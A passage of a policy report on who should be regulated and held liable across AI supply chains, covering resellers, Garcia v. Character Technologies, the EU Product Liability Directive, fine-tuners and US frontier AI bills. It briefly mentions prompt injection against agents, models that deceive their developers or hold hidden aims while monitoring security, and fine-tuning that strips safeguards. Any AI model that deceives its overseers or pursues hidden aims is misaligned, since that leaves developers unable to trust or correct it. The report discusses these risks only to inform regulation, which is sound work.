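A bank owes a depositor money until it pays her back, so she can lose her savings if a record is lost, but a request to a model ends within seconds or minutes. If a routing service went bankrupt, its customers might lose prepaid credit and have to find another supplier, but no developer would be holding their money.

Resellers also have no ledger that would expose false customer identities. Daily reconciliation works in banking because the customers' balances have to add up to the amount in the pool, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong even before anyone knows what. A routing service could compare the usage it bills to customers with the usage developers bill to it, but the totals might match even if half the customers had given false names. Resellers' records need a different check, such as testing whether the reseller can trace a sample of requests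 to real people or companies.

The people in the records also have different interests. Synapse's customers badly wanted their banks to identify them, and many could produce statements to help. Someone who buys resold access to attack a hospital wants to stay unidentified. A missing record in that case harms the attacker's victim, who has no account with anyone in the chain and so no contract to enforce.

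### Who should have to identify the customer?

The simplest rule would require the few upstream developers to verify the identity of everyone who opens an account, but it would identify only the routing service or cloud company, not the people who use the model through it. A stolen account would also pass, because the check was done on its real owner. And if the rule covered every casual user, millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to help catch relatively few criminals.

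A developer could instead require its resellers, by contract, to identify their customers. This gives the job to the company that deals with the customer, and it can start without a new law. Synapse's history is the main argument against relying on contracts alone. Its contracts assigned the record-keeping clearly enough, but they didn't require anyone to tell a regulator when the records stopped matching.

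A contract, or a law that dictates its terms, could fix some of this by requiring a reseller to keep a copy of its customer records where the developer or a regulator could reach it if the reseller failed. The FDIC's proposal had a similar aim. According to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposes Rule to Strengthen Banks’ Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*, the agency's chairman at the time wanted banks to know who owned a deposit even if the middleman collapsed. An AI reseller's copy could leave out the conversations, because a list of who held which account and when would usually be enough to trace a flagged request and would intrude much less on privacy.

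The US government has considered combining direct duties on companies with duties that those companies pass on to their resellers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposal mainly concerned rented computing power, so it might not have covered a routing service that sold only access to models. It also did not cover American customers.

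Direct registration would make resellers answerable to a regulator, whatever their contracts said. Financial regulators have tended to extend identity checks this way, one type of firm at a time. KPMG's *Regulatory Agendas* (2026) lists a proposed identification rule for issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, and another planned for investment advisers. Unauthorised resellers wouldn't register, but prosecutors could then charge them with selling without registration, which is easier to prove than involvement in a particular attack. Developers could also refuse to sell in bulk to anyone not on the register.

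Resellers are hard to define because every wrapper in some sense sells access to someone else's model. If the law covered only companies that pass on a model unchanged, a routing service could add a few instructions and call itself a wrapper. Covering every wrapper would force a two-person start-up to register before selling a recipe app. A threshold based on how much access a company sells would spare the start-up, but it would also tempt resellers to split into smaller companies to stay below it.

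The amount of checking could also depend on the risk. The US Treasury's financial crimes office proposed something similar for banks in November 2026, and the FDIC (2026) welcomed it as a way to let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. An AI reseller might need only a working payment method from someone who buys a few dollars' worth of access to an ordinary model, but proof of identity from anyone who wants to run a highly capable model around the clock.

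Registration with checks of this kind, backed by records that survive the reseller, looks better than either of the other approaches alone. It puts the duty on the company that takes the customer's money and lets a regulator test whether that company is fulfilling it. It would be most useful against abuse that passes through legitimate resellers. Developers would still have to find and close the accounts of illicit ones.

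## Who pays when a product built on another company's model causes harm

Registration would cover only the resellers that lawmakers had thought to include, but liability law doesn't depend on such a list. Someone who is harmed can sue the companies that may have caused the harm, and a court decides which of them must pay, regardless of their size or how much compute they used. If the product runs on another company's model, the court must also decide how far up the supply chain responsibility goes. A Florida judge considered that question in 2025, and a new EU law settles part of it.

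### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so the order doesn't establish any of the facts.

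Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months and had romantic and sexual conversations with its characters. The app was rated suitable for children of 12 until August 2024. She also alleged that the founders had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google. When Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, they left and started Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to Character's model, and Google rehired the founders.

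Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, under which a claimant has to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The defendants replied that the app was a service. American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and one had rejected a claim over a stabbing allegedly inspired by a video game. But in 2022 a Florida court accepted that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the claimant said its design had distracted a driver.

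The judge drew the same distinction between an app's design and its content. Garcia could bring product claims over the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could apply to many other cases, because a lawyer can blame almost any harmful answer on a missing filter.

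### Google as the maker of a component

Google argued that it hadn't made or distributed the app. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if a defect in its component caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The judge found Garcia's allegations about Google's role in the app sufficient to keep Google in the case. Garcia claimed that the app's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips. The judge thought Google would have supplied no component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. The Star's *Google,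 AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reports that Google strongly disagreed and denied creating any component of the app.

Garcia could also argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She would have to prove that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help, a test that excludes suppliers of routine services. The judge pointed to allegations that Google's staff had researched LaMDA's dangers and that Google had adapted its computing services to Character's needs. The knowledge requirement gives suppliers some reason not to monitor their customers closely, because a developer that reads its customers' logs is more likely to know about a dangerous product than one that keeps no logs.

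Character Technologies had its own model, so the case doesn't directly test liability for a wrapper. A claim against the supplier of a wrapper's model would be easier in one respect, because nobody would seriously dispute, for example, that OpenAI supplied the model in FoloToy's bear. The parties would argue about whether the model was defective or whether FoloToy had used a sound model badly.

### The settlement and later cases

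Garcia settled the case with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, before trial, and the defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* notes that the companies didn't disclose the terms.

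Because the case settled, no court decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The order doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a supplier can be made to defend itself in such a case, which may be expensive enough to make it settle. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* predicts that claimants will use the same theories against model developers and cloud companies. Some cloud companies have a good defense, because the judge relied on Google's help going well beyond renting out ordinary computing power.

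Companies are also still contesting the ruling on products. In May 2026 Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

Courts have found it easier to hold a business responsible for a chatbot on its own website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm against a medical practice whose chatbot had misled consumers. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. The ruling concerned the deployer, so it doesn't settle whether the practice could recover its losses from the chatbot's supplier.

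### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, so a European claimant won't have to argue that it is one, as Garcia did. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the definition includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software.

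Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Three kinds of company matter most for AI:

- **The manufacturer** develops the product or sells it under its own name. A wrapper's maker is the manufacturer of its app.
- **The component maker** is liable if its defective component makes the whole product defective. Software can be a component, so a rented model probably counts as one.
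- **The modifier** becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also adds to the danger.

That last test doesn't depend on compute, so a fine-tuner far below the EU's one-third threshold could still be liable for injuries if it weakened the model's safeguards.

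If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

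These rules help claimants most when the company has kept records. The company must disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a developer that never logged a conversation may have nothing to disclose and may avoid the first presumption.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Neither the worker who cashed in her pension on bad advice nor a job applicant whom a recruitment tool had marked down would have a claim under the directive.

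In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient. But the AI Act's fines go to public authorities, so they don't compensate a harmed worker or applicant.

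### How many countries have adopted it?

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close, but it found no public progress in Portugal, Spain or three other countries. Germany published its law on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), bringing the total to at least four. Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

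The delay matters to victims because they generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. A user of the Lisbon start-up's software might therefore have a weaker claim in Portugal than in Germany.

Countries will also deliberately set different rules on a few points. One is the "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products and Finland excludes it. An AI company might use the defence by arguing that no known test would have revealed how its model would behave.

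### One health app under both systems

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights for free. A fine-tuner trains the model on health conversations and sells the result to a start-up, which builds an app. A user who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can add ibuprofen. The original model would have warned her about bleeding, but the fine-tuning accidentally weakened that caution. The app tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital.

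| Claim against | In Florida, if courts follow *Garcia* | In Germany, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up | Good, if she blames the app's design and not just its words | Good; it is the manufacturer |
| The fine-tuner | Good, if she can show that its model was defective | Good, as a component maker and perhaps as a modifier |
| The original developer | Weak; the fine-tuner introduced the fault | Weak, and the open-source exemption may rule it out |

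**The start-up.** In Florida, the user would probably argue that the start-up failed to test the app on drug interactions or to make it refer such questions to a pharmacist. She could also sue for negligence, a claim that doesn't depend on whether the app is a product.

In Germany, the start-up might argue that information harmed her, and that information isn't a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The app is different because it produces the advice itself, and the directive expressly covers software. A court would probably treat the app as the product and the bad advice as evidence of a defect, but the line between information and product isn't yet clear.

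**The fine-tuner** supplied the component that failed. In Germany it could escape liability by showing that the fault lay in the app's design or in the start-up's instructions. The development risk defence would be harder to use. Williams and colleagues had already collected experiments in which harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards, so a careful fine-tuner would have known to test for this.

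The Florida judge's remark about publicly available technology would help the original developer, but less than it helped Google, because the remark concerned technology similar to Google's, whereas published weights are the working component itself. A better defence in either country is that the model was safe when the developer released it.

The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that released the model for research would probably be exempt. A company that charges for the software, or takes users' personal data in exchange for it (except to improve its security or compatibility), isn't exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky, a small software maker, suspects that the business context matters more than whether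 the software is free, though he isn't sure.

If the model itself had been defective and its developer were exempt, the start-up would still be liable for the defect, because it built the free software into a commercial product. The exemption therefore shifts liability from the developer to the companies that use the software, which is reasonable if those companies can pay.

### When the app maker has no money

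Suppose the user's damages come to 200,000 in the local currency, the start-up is bankrupt and the fine-tuner is solvent. In Germany she can collect the full 200,000 from the fine-tuner. In Florida, courts usually divide damages by each company's share of fault, so if the jury puts 70% of the blame on the start-up and 30% on the fine-tuner, she receives 60,000.

If the start-up fine-tuned an exempt open-source model itself, nobody else has to pay in either place. This arrangement is cheap, so it may well be common among small companies. The directive allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through special funds, much as the CFPB's penalty fund did for Synapse's customers, but doesn't require it.

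Contracts between the companies affect only which of them bears the loss in the end. A fine-tuner might make the start-up sign an indemnity, a promise to cover any damages the fine-tuner has to pay. The user isn't bound by it, and under the directive a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes her. If the start-up goes bankrupt, it can't honour the indemnity. A small software supplier can also ask the company that buys its component to waive the right to recover damages from the supplier, which the directive expressly permits.

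Insurance is more useful because the insurer can pay after the start-up has failed. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury. The directive doesn't require companies to buy insurance, but a fine-tuner that might have to pay for a start-up's mistakes has good reason to ask for proof of insurance before selling to it. Joint liability may therefore make suppliers vet their customers more carefully than developers did when PIRG signed up to build toy chatbots.

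### Could liability replace perimeter rules?

The argument for relying on liability alone is that it avoids the boundary problem. A company can't escape a lawsuit by staying just below a compute threshold or by marketing its chatbot as some other kind of product. Companies usually know their own products better than a regulator does, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

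Character.AI's behavior is some evidence for this. By the time it settled, it had added parental controls and banned under-18s from open-ended chat, although no court had found it liable. Bad publicity and the threat of new laws may also have contributed. The changes came too late for the families who sued, and Garcia's case did not settle until January 2026, almost two years after her son died.

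It can also be hard to prove that an AI product caused the harm. Sewell's therapist didn't know about the app and blamed his problems on social media, while his mother later alleged that the app was the cause. When an AI product does a little harm to many people, each may have too small a claim to justify a lawsuit, or may never learn that the product was at fault.

Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a start-up's product has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a $100,000 test that removed the risk would prevent ten times its cost in expected damage. But if the start-up has only $2 million in assets, its own expected loss is $2,000, and it would save money by skipping the test. Liability is least reliable as a deterrent for damage on this scale, which is the kind that the frontier laws in California,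 New York and Illinois concern.

A foreign defendant can be equally hard to reach. If a Berlin shop imports FoloToy's bear, the directive lets an injured child's family sue the shop as the importer. But an app that users download directly from a foreign company's website may have no importer. An app store is liable only in limited circumstances, for example if it appears to be the seller.

John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could discourage useful AI systems because courts see the person who was harmed but not the many people who benefited. His argument is a reason to be careful about how much companies must pay, but it doesn't support relying on liability alone, because a legislature that wanted weaker liability would have to rely more on other rules.

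Perimeter rules can also make lawsuits easier to win. Under the directive, a court must presume a product was defective if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Once the AI Act's delayed high-risk requirements take effect, a health app that counts as a medical device may have to meet them, which would give an injured user a standard to cite and records to request.

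## Two proposals for redrawing the line, and the bills in Congress

Lawsuits can't replace safety rules, so lawmakers still have to decide which AI companies those rules should cover. In one 2025 proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover the few companies that spend the most on frontier research. In another, Williams and colleagues are more worried about the thousands of companies that modify other people's models. Two bills and a discussion draft in Congress all concentrate on frontier developers.

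### A rule for the biggest spenders

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research counts if its foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or add a compute test.

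A spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. California's revenue test leaves such a laboratory with only the lighter duties. A spending test would also cover a company that trains many small models instead of one large one, if the total cost is high enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do. The requirements could range from disclosing their riskiest activities to being inspected by the government as constantly as nuclear plants are.

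Their approach does avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Under California's law, somebody has to decide which changes to a model are substantial enough to need a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its systems. It might also have to report major decisions in between, whether or not it called the result a new model. This works well inside one company, but when another company fine-tunes the model, somebody still has to decide who is responsible for the new version, and a spending test can't settle that.

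### The case against compute thresholds

A small model like o1-mini can outperform much larger ones, and it is hard to say which computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after training. OpenAI's o1 does better the longer it works on a question, and a training compute threshold does not count that extra work. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, each far below the threshold.

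Models can be dangerous in combination, too. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Neither may be especially dangerous alone, but the agent could query the weaker model. A rule based on testing each model separately might miss this, while a regulator that examined the whole company would have a chance of noticing it.

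They accept that the counting problems have answers, but worry that states might choose different ones, so a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. The European Commission has since settled several of these questions for the EU, which suggests that a single authority can manage the problem. The objection about thinking time is harder to answer, because the same model can be more or less capable depending on how long someone lets it run.

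A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made this complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and that Sacks thought it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That much computing costs about $11 million at the chip price assumed earlier. His worry is plausible, since Cursor's Composer 2 took slightly more than 10^25 operations by the rough estimate given earlier. A law could address this by adding a spending test or raising the threshold over time.

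A law could cover any model that proves to be dangerous, for example because it readily deceives its developer, instead of using proxies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for danger. The public currently relies on developers to investigate their own models, so such a law could leave everyone knowing less about the risks.

### Texas HB 1709 and the case against use-based rules

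Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that lawmakers in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

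The word "decision" caused the trouble because it included the small choices that lead to a final one. When an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have needed an impact assessment to post it, and perhaps another to ask a language model for help writing the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but by their own account the bill exempted business users that the federal government classes as small, so the example works only for a larger employer.

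Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such a law to slow the spread of useful AI, because if every use carries legal risk, senior managers will want to approve each one. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies bring most of their economic benefit when people throughout the economy adopt and experiment with them.

HB 1709 is good evidence that a use-based rule can be far too broad, but not that every such rule must be. California's ban on AI toys, for example, covers one kind of product, and few employers will break it by accident. But a company may be able to avoid a narrow rule by redesigning or relabeling its product. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other argument, that a deployer can't detect deception a model learned in training, doesn't depend on how well the law is drafted. The deployer may even be one of the victims of that deception. This argument is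 a strong reason to regulate the developer, but only for dangers that begin in training.

### Splitting the company, and danger behind the frontier

A company that spends $1.8 billion a year could create two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each, and neither would meet a $1 billion test. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners when someone has abused it. Banking regulators can treat companies under common control as one. There are so few frontier developers that a sham would probably be obvious.

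This is a good answer for subsidiaries. A common-control test is probably the better tool, since a regulator can apply it in advance, whereas courts usually pierce the veil after something has gone wrong. But neither tool clearly covers independent companies that work together. Google got a licence to Character's model and rehired the company's founders without buying it. Three laboratories could also each spend $900 million and share their results. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "related entities acting in concert", which might cover such a partnership, but their sample statute has no clause covering it.

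Ball and Ramakrishnan think a different objection may be more serious. If, in a few years, a model that costs $20 million to develop can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would be far below any sensible spending threshold. They argue that a rule for the biggest spenders would still be necessary, since the most advanced developers would keep creating new risks, but they accept that it might not be enough. They say that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

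They consider a second entity-based rule, which could cover firms behind the frontier, but only while there were few enough of them to supervise. They also consider having governments restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Their clearest support is for heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

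Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this as a future problem, arising once dangerous capabilities have spread. Part of it may arise sooner, because a small company doesn't have to develop a capability that a published model already has. A fine-tuner can cheaply weaken the safeguards of a model with published weights, and a test based on the fine-tuner's own spending will almost never cover that company.

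### How far the comparison with banks goes

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and contrast both with drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and once it has left the factory, the company's later actions generally don't make it more dangerous. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI is more like banking, since a developer has to keep defending its model against new attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reads and obeys them.

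The choice depends, under the test proposed by Borio and colleagues, on whether a failure would start with the firm or with the activity. Several of the harms that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the firm. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a hostile government steals it. A model with hidden aims might both help train its successor and monitor the developer's security, so one failure could spread to everything the developer makes. These risks come from how a company's activities combine, much as a bank's risks come from combining deposits with long-term loans.

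Other harms could occur at a wrapper even if every developer were perfectly sound:

- A toymaker could leave out age limits that the model's developer told it to add.
- The pension start-up could load last year's tax rules into its assistant.
- A recruitment company could encourage employers to treat a rough score as a final decision.

A regulator could restrain each of these without knowing much about the rest of the company, so the test favours activity rules for them.

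Prompt injection falls partly on each side of the line, so rules for both the developer and the company deploying its model would make sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan count it among the risks of a widely used frontier system, and the developer can make its model harder to trick. But if a start-up connects the model to a customer's email and bank account and never asks her to confirm a payment, the start-up has decided how much damage a successful attack can do.

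The comparison with banks also supports a wider rule than the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. A wrapper provides a continuing service too, and a careless change to its instructions can make it unsafe overnight. The largest banks face stricter requirements, but even a small one needs a licence and capital. A $1 billion threshold with nothing below it is closer to the American council's power to pick out a few systemically important firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly reply that customers don't lose their savings when a wrapper fails, and that they want other kinds of rule alongside theirs.

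### Three ways to deal with companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's general-purpose model through fine-tuning, "scaffolding" or some other technique. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. The definition therefore covers some wrappers, probably including a start-up that builds an agent to fill in and submit pension forms. It excludes companies that use a model unchanged, such as a start-up that puts its logo on a rented chatbot. The EU's one-third rule excludes both start-ups because it counts only training.

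The paper focuses on the EU and Britain. It assumes that governments will regulate upstream developers anyway, and considers what, if anything, they should add to those rules.

Policymakers could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the developer that made the change. But downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world, so a single set of duties would suit few of them and burden the smallest most. Some also know too little about the original model to test their modified version properly.

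Williams and colleagues would therefore use criteria to select only some downstream developers, ideally those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They report that modifications may be more dangerous if the original model is highly capable or its weights are public, so capability and public weights are natural criteria. Either would be a better guide to danger than the amount of training the modifier did, because removing safeguards takes so little training. Even a rule that required both would cover many harmless projects, since popular open-weight models are often very capable.

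Governments could instead make upstream developers responsible for limiting what modifications can do. A developer might have to build in stronger safeguards or refuse certain kinds of fine-tuning. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it may make developers too restrictive. If their safeguards fail, the regulator has no direct power over the company that modified the model. The approach works best when the fine-tuning runs on the developer's own computers, though researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions even under that arrangement. A developer that publishes its weights has to put all its safeguards in place before release.

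The lightest option is to clarify how liability law applies to downstream developers and to publish voluntary guidance. This would bring no new firms under regulation, but Williams and colleagues doubt it would be enough. The EU's new product liability rules have since clarified part of the law by treating a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, though liability does little to deter a company with few assets.

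The paper draws its case studies from medicines, aviation, and chemicals and food, which divide the work in different ways. A company altering another manufacturer's aircraft generally needs its own approval, which covers the change and its effect on the rest of the aircraft. A generic drug's maker can rely on the original drug's safety trials if it shows that its copy behaves the same way in the body. EU law puts more of the work upstream for chemicals that people can turn into explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious orders. The aviation approach depends on authorities knowing which aircraft exist and who works on them, and nobody keeps a comparable register of downloaded AI models.

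Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine the options in stages. Governments should publish guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. Any regulation of upstream developers should include duties to reduce the risks from modification. Governments should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

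This order makes sense because the cheapest measures come first and most small companies may never face a legal duty. Its weak point is monitoring. Without a good count of downstream developers or a reliable way to trace an incident to a modification, a government might not notice when the last stage was needed. Requiring incident reports to name the original model and any known modifications would help.

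### One fine-tuner and one wrapper

Suppose a ten-person company downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends $50,000 training it on virology papers to help vaccine researchers. The training accidentally weakens the model's refusal to help with dangerous pathogens. A second company rents the original model, leaves it unchanged, and uses it to sell a pension assistant, which gives bad advice because the company wrote poor instructions.

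| | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Virology fine-tuner | Outside; it spends far too little | Guidance first, then direct duties if it can still create an unacceptable risk |
| Original developer | Covered if it spends over $1 billion a year | Has to reduce the risks from modification |
| Pension wrapper | Outside; it spends far too little | Outside; it doesn't modify the model |

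Williams and colleagues' proposal deals better with the fine-tuner than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but only in its last stage. Until then, nobody would have to check whether the virology model still refused dangerous requests. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could require the original developer to consider modifications before publishing the weights, but that would depend on requirements they leave open.

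Neither proposal helps the pension customer, nor is it meant to, so a government could adopt both and still need a rule about financial advice. The two fit together fairly well, since one describes how to choose which upstream developers to regulate and the other how to deal with companies that change those developers' models.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad federal AI law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, it could have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Law firms told most of their clients not to worry about the draft's main duties. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) said they wouldn't apply to most companies that use AI models in their daily operations.

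The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three other sponsors and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that each higher tier carries the duties of those below it.

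| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
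| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | A licensed outside body assesses whether the safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The bill combines the compute test in the state laws with a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The spending test fixes an oddity in the state laws, since an insurer with $2 billion in revenue that fine-tuned a frontier model could count as a large developer in California. That insurer is very unlikely to meet the bill's threshold of $1 billion spent on AI development in three years. The bill also covers a laboratory that spends heavily but has modest sales. A laboratory with no sales avoids the two upper tiers, however much it spends, because it fails the revenue test.

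Companies could exploit some of the bill's wording. The bill adds affiliates' spending together, which is the usual way to deal with a company that splits itself up. But it defines an affiliate in terms of control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, even though direct ownership is the simplest way to split a company. This is probably a drafting mistake.

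The bill also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects start-ups as computing gets cheaper, which is Sacks's concern. But if models trained with 10^24 operations became dangerous, a problem for which Ball and Ramakrishnan had no good answer, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

Like the state laws, the bill leaves unclear whether the virology company would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model. Its wording is closest to Illinois's, which gives less support than California's to the narrow reading that a company counts only if it used that much computing itself. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, said it focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules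 for advanced AI*. That suggests Congress wouldn't mean to cover a ten-person fine-tuner.

The answer would matter more under the U.S. House of Representatives bill than under the state laws, which fine only large developers. The bill would allow a penalty of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer, and each day would count as a new violation. On the broad reading, a start-up that failed to publish a short report about its fine-tuned model could within a week owe more than it had raised from investors.

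The reporting duties don't apply to wrappers, resellers or businesses that use a rented model, unless they also train a frontier model. The bill's definition of deploying a model is broad enough to cover reselling, but only a frontier developer has to publish a report when it deploys one. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

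The bill does address modification from the upstream side. A developer substantially modifies a model if it significantly changes how it deploys the model, such as by offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish another report. This is a mild version of the upstream option that Williams and colleagues describe, because it requires the developer to disclose what it is doing but not to prevent dangerous modifications.

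### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026 (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe these two proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act as similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

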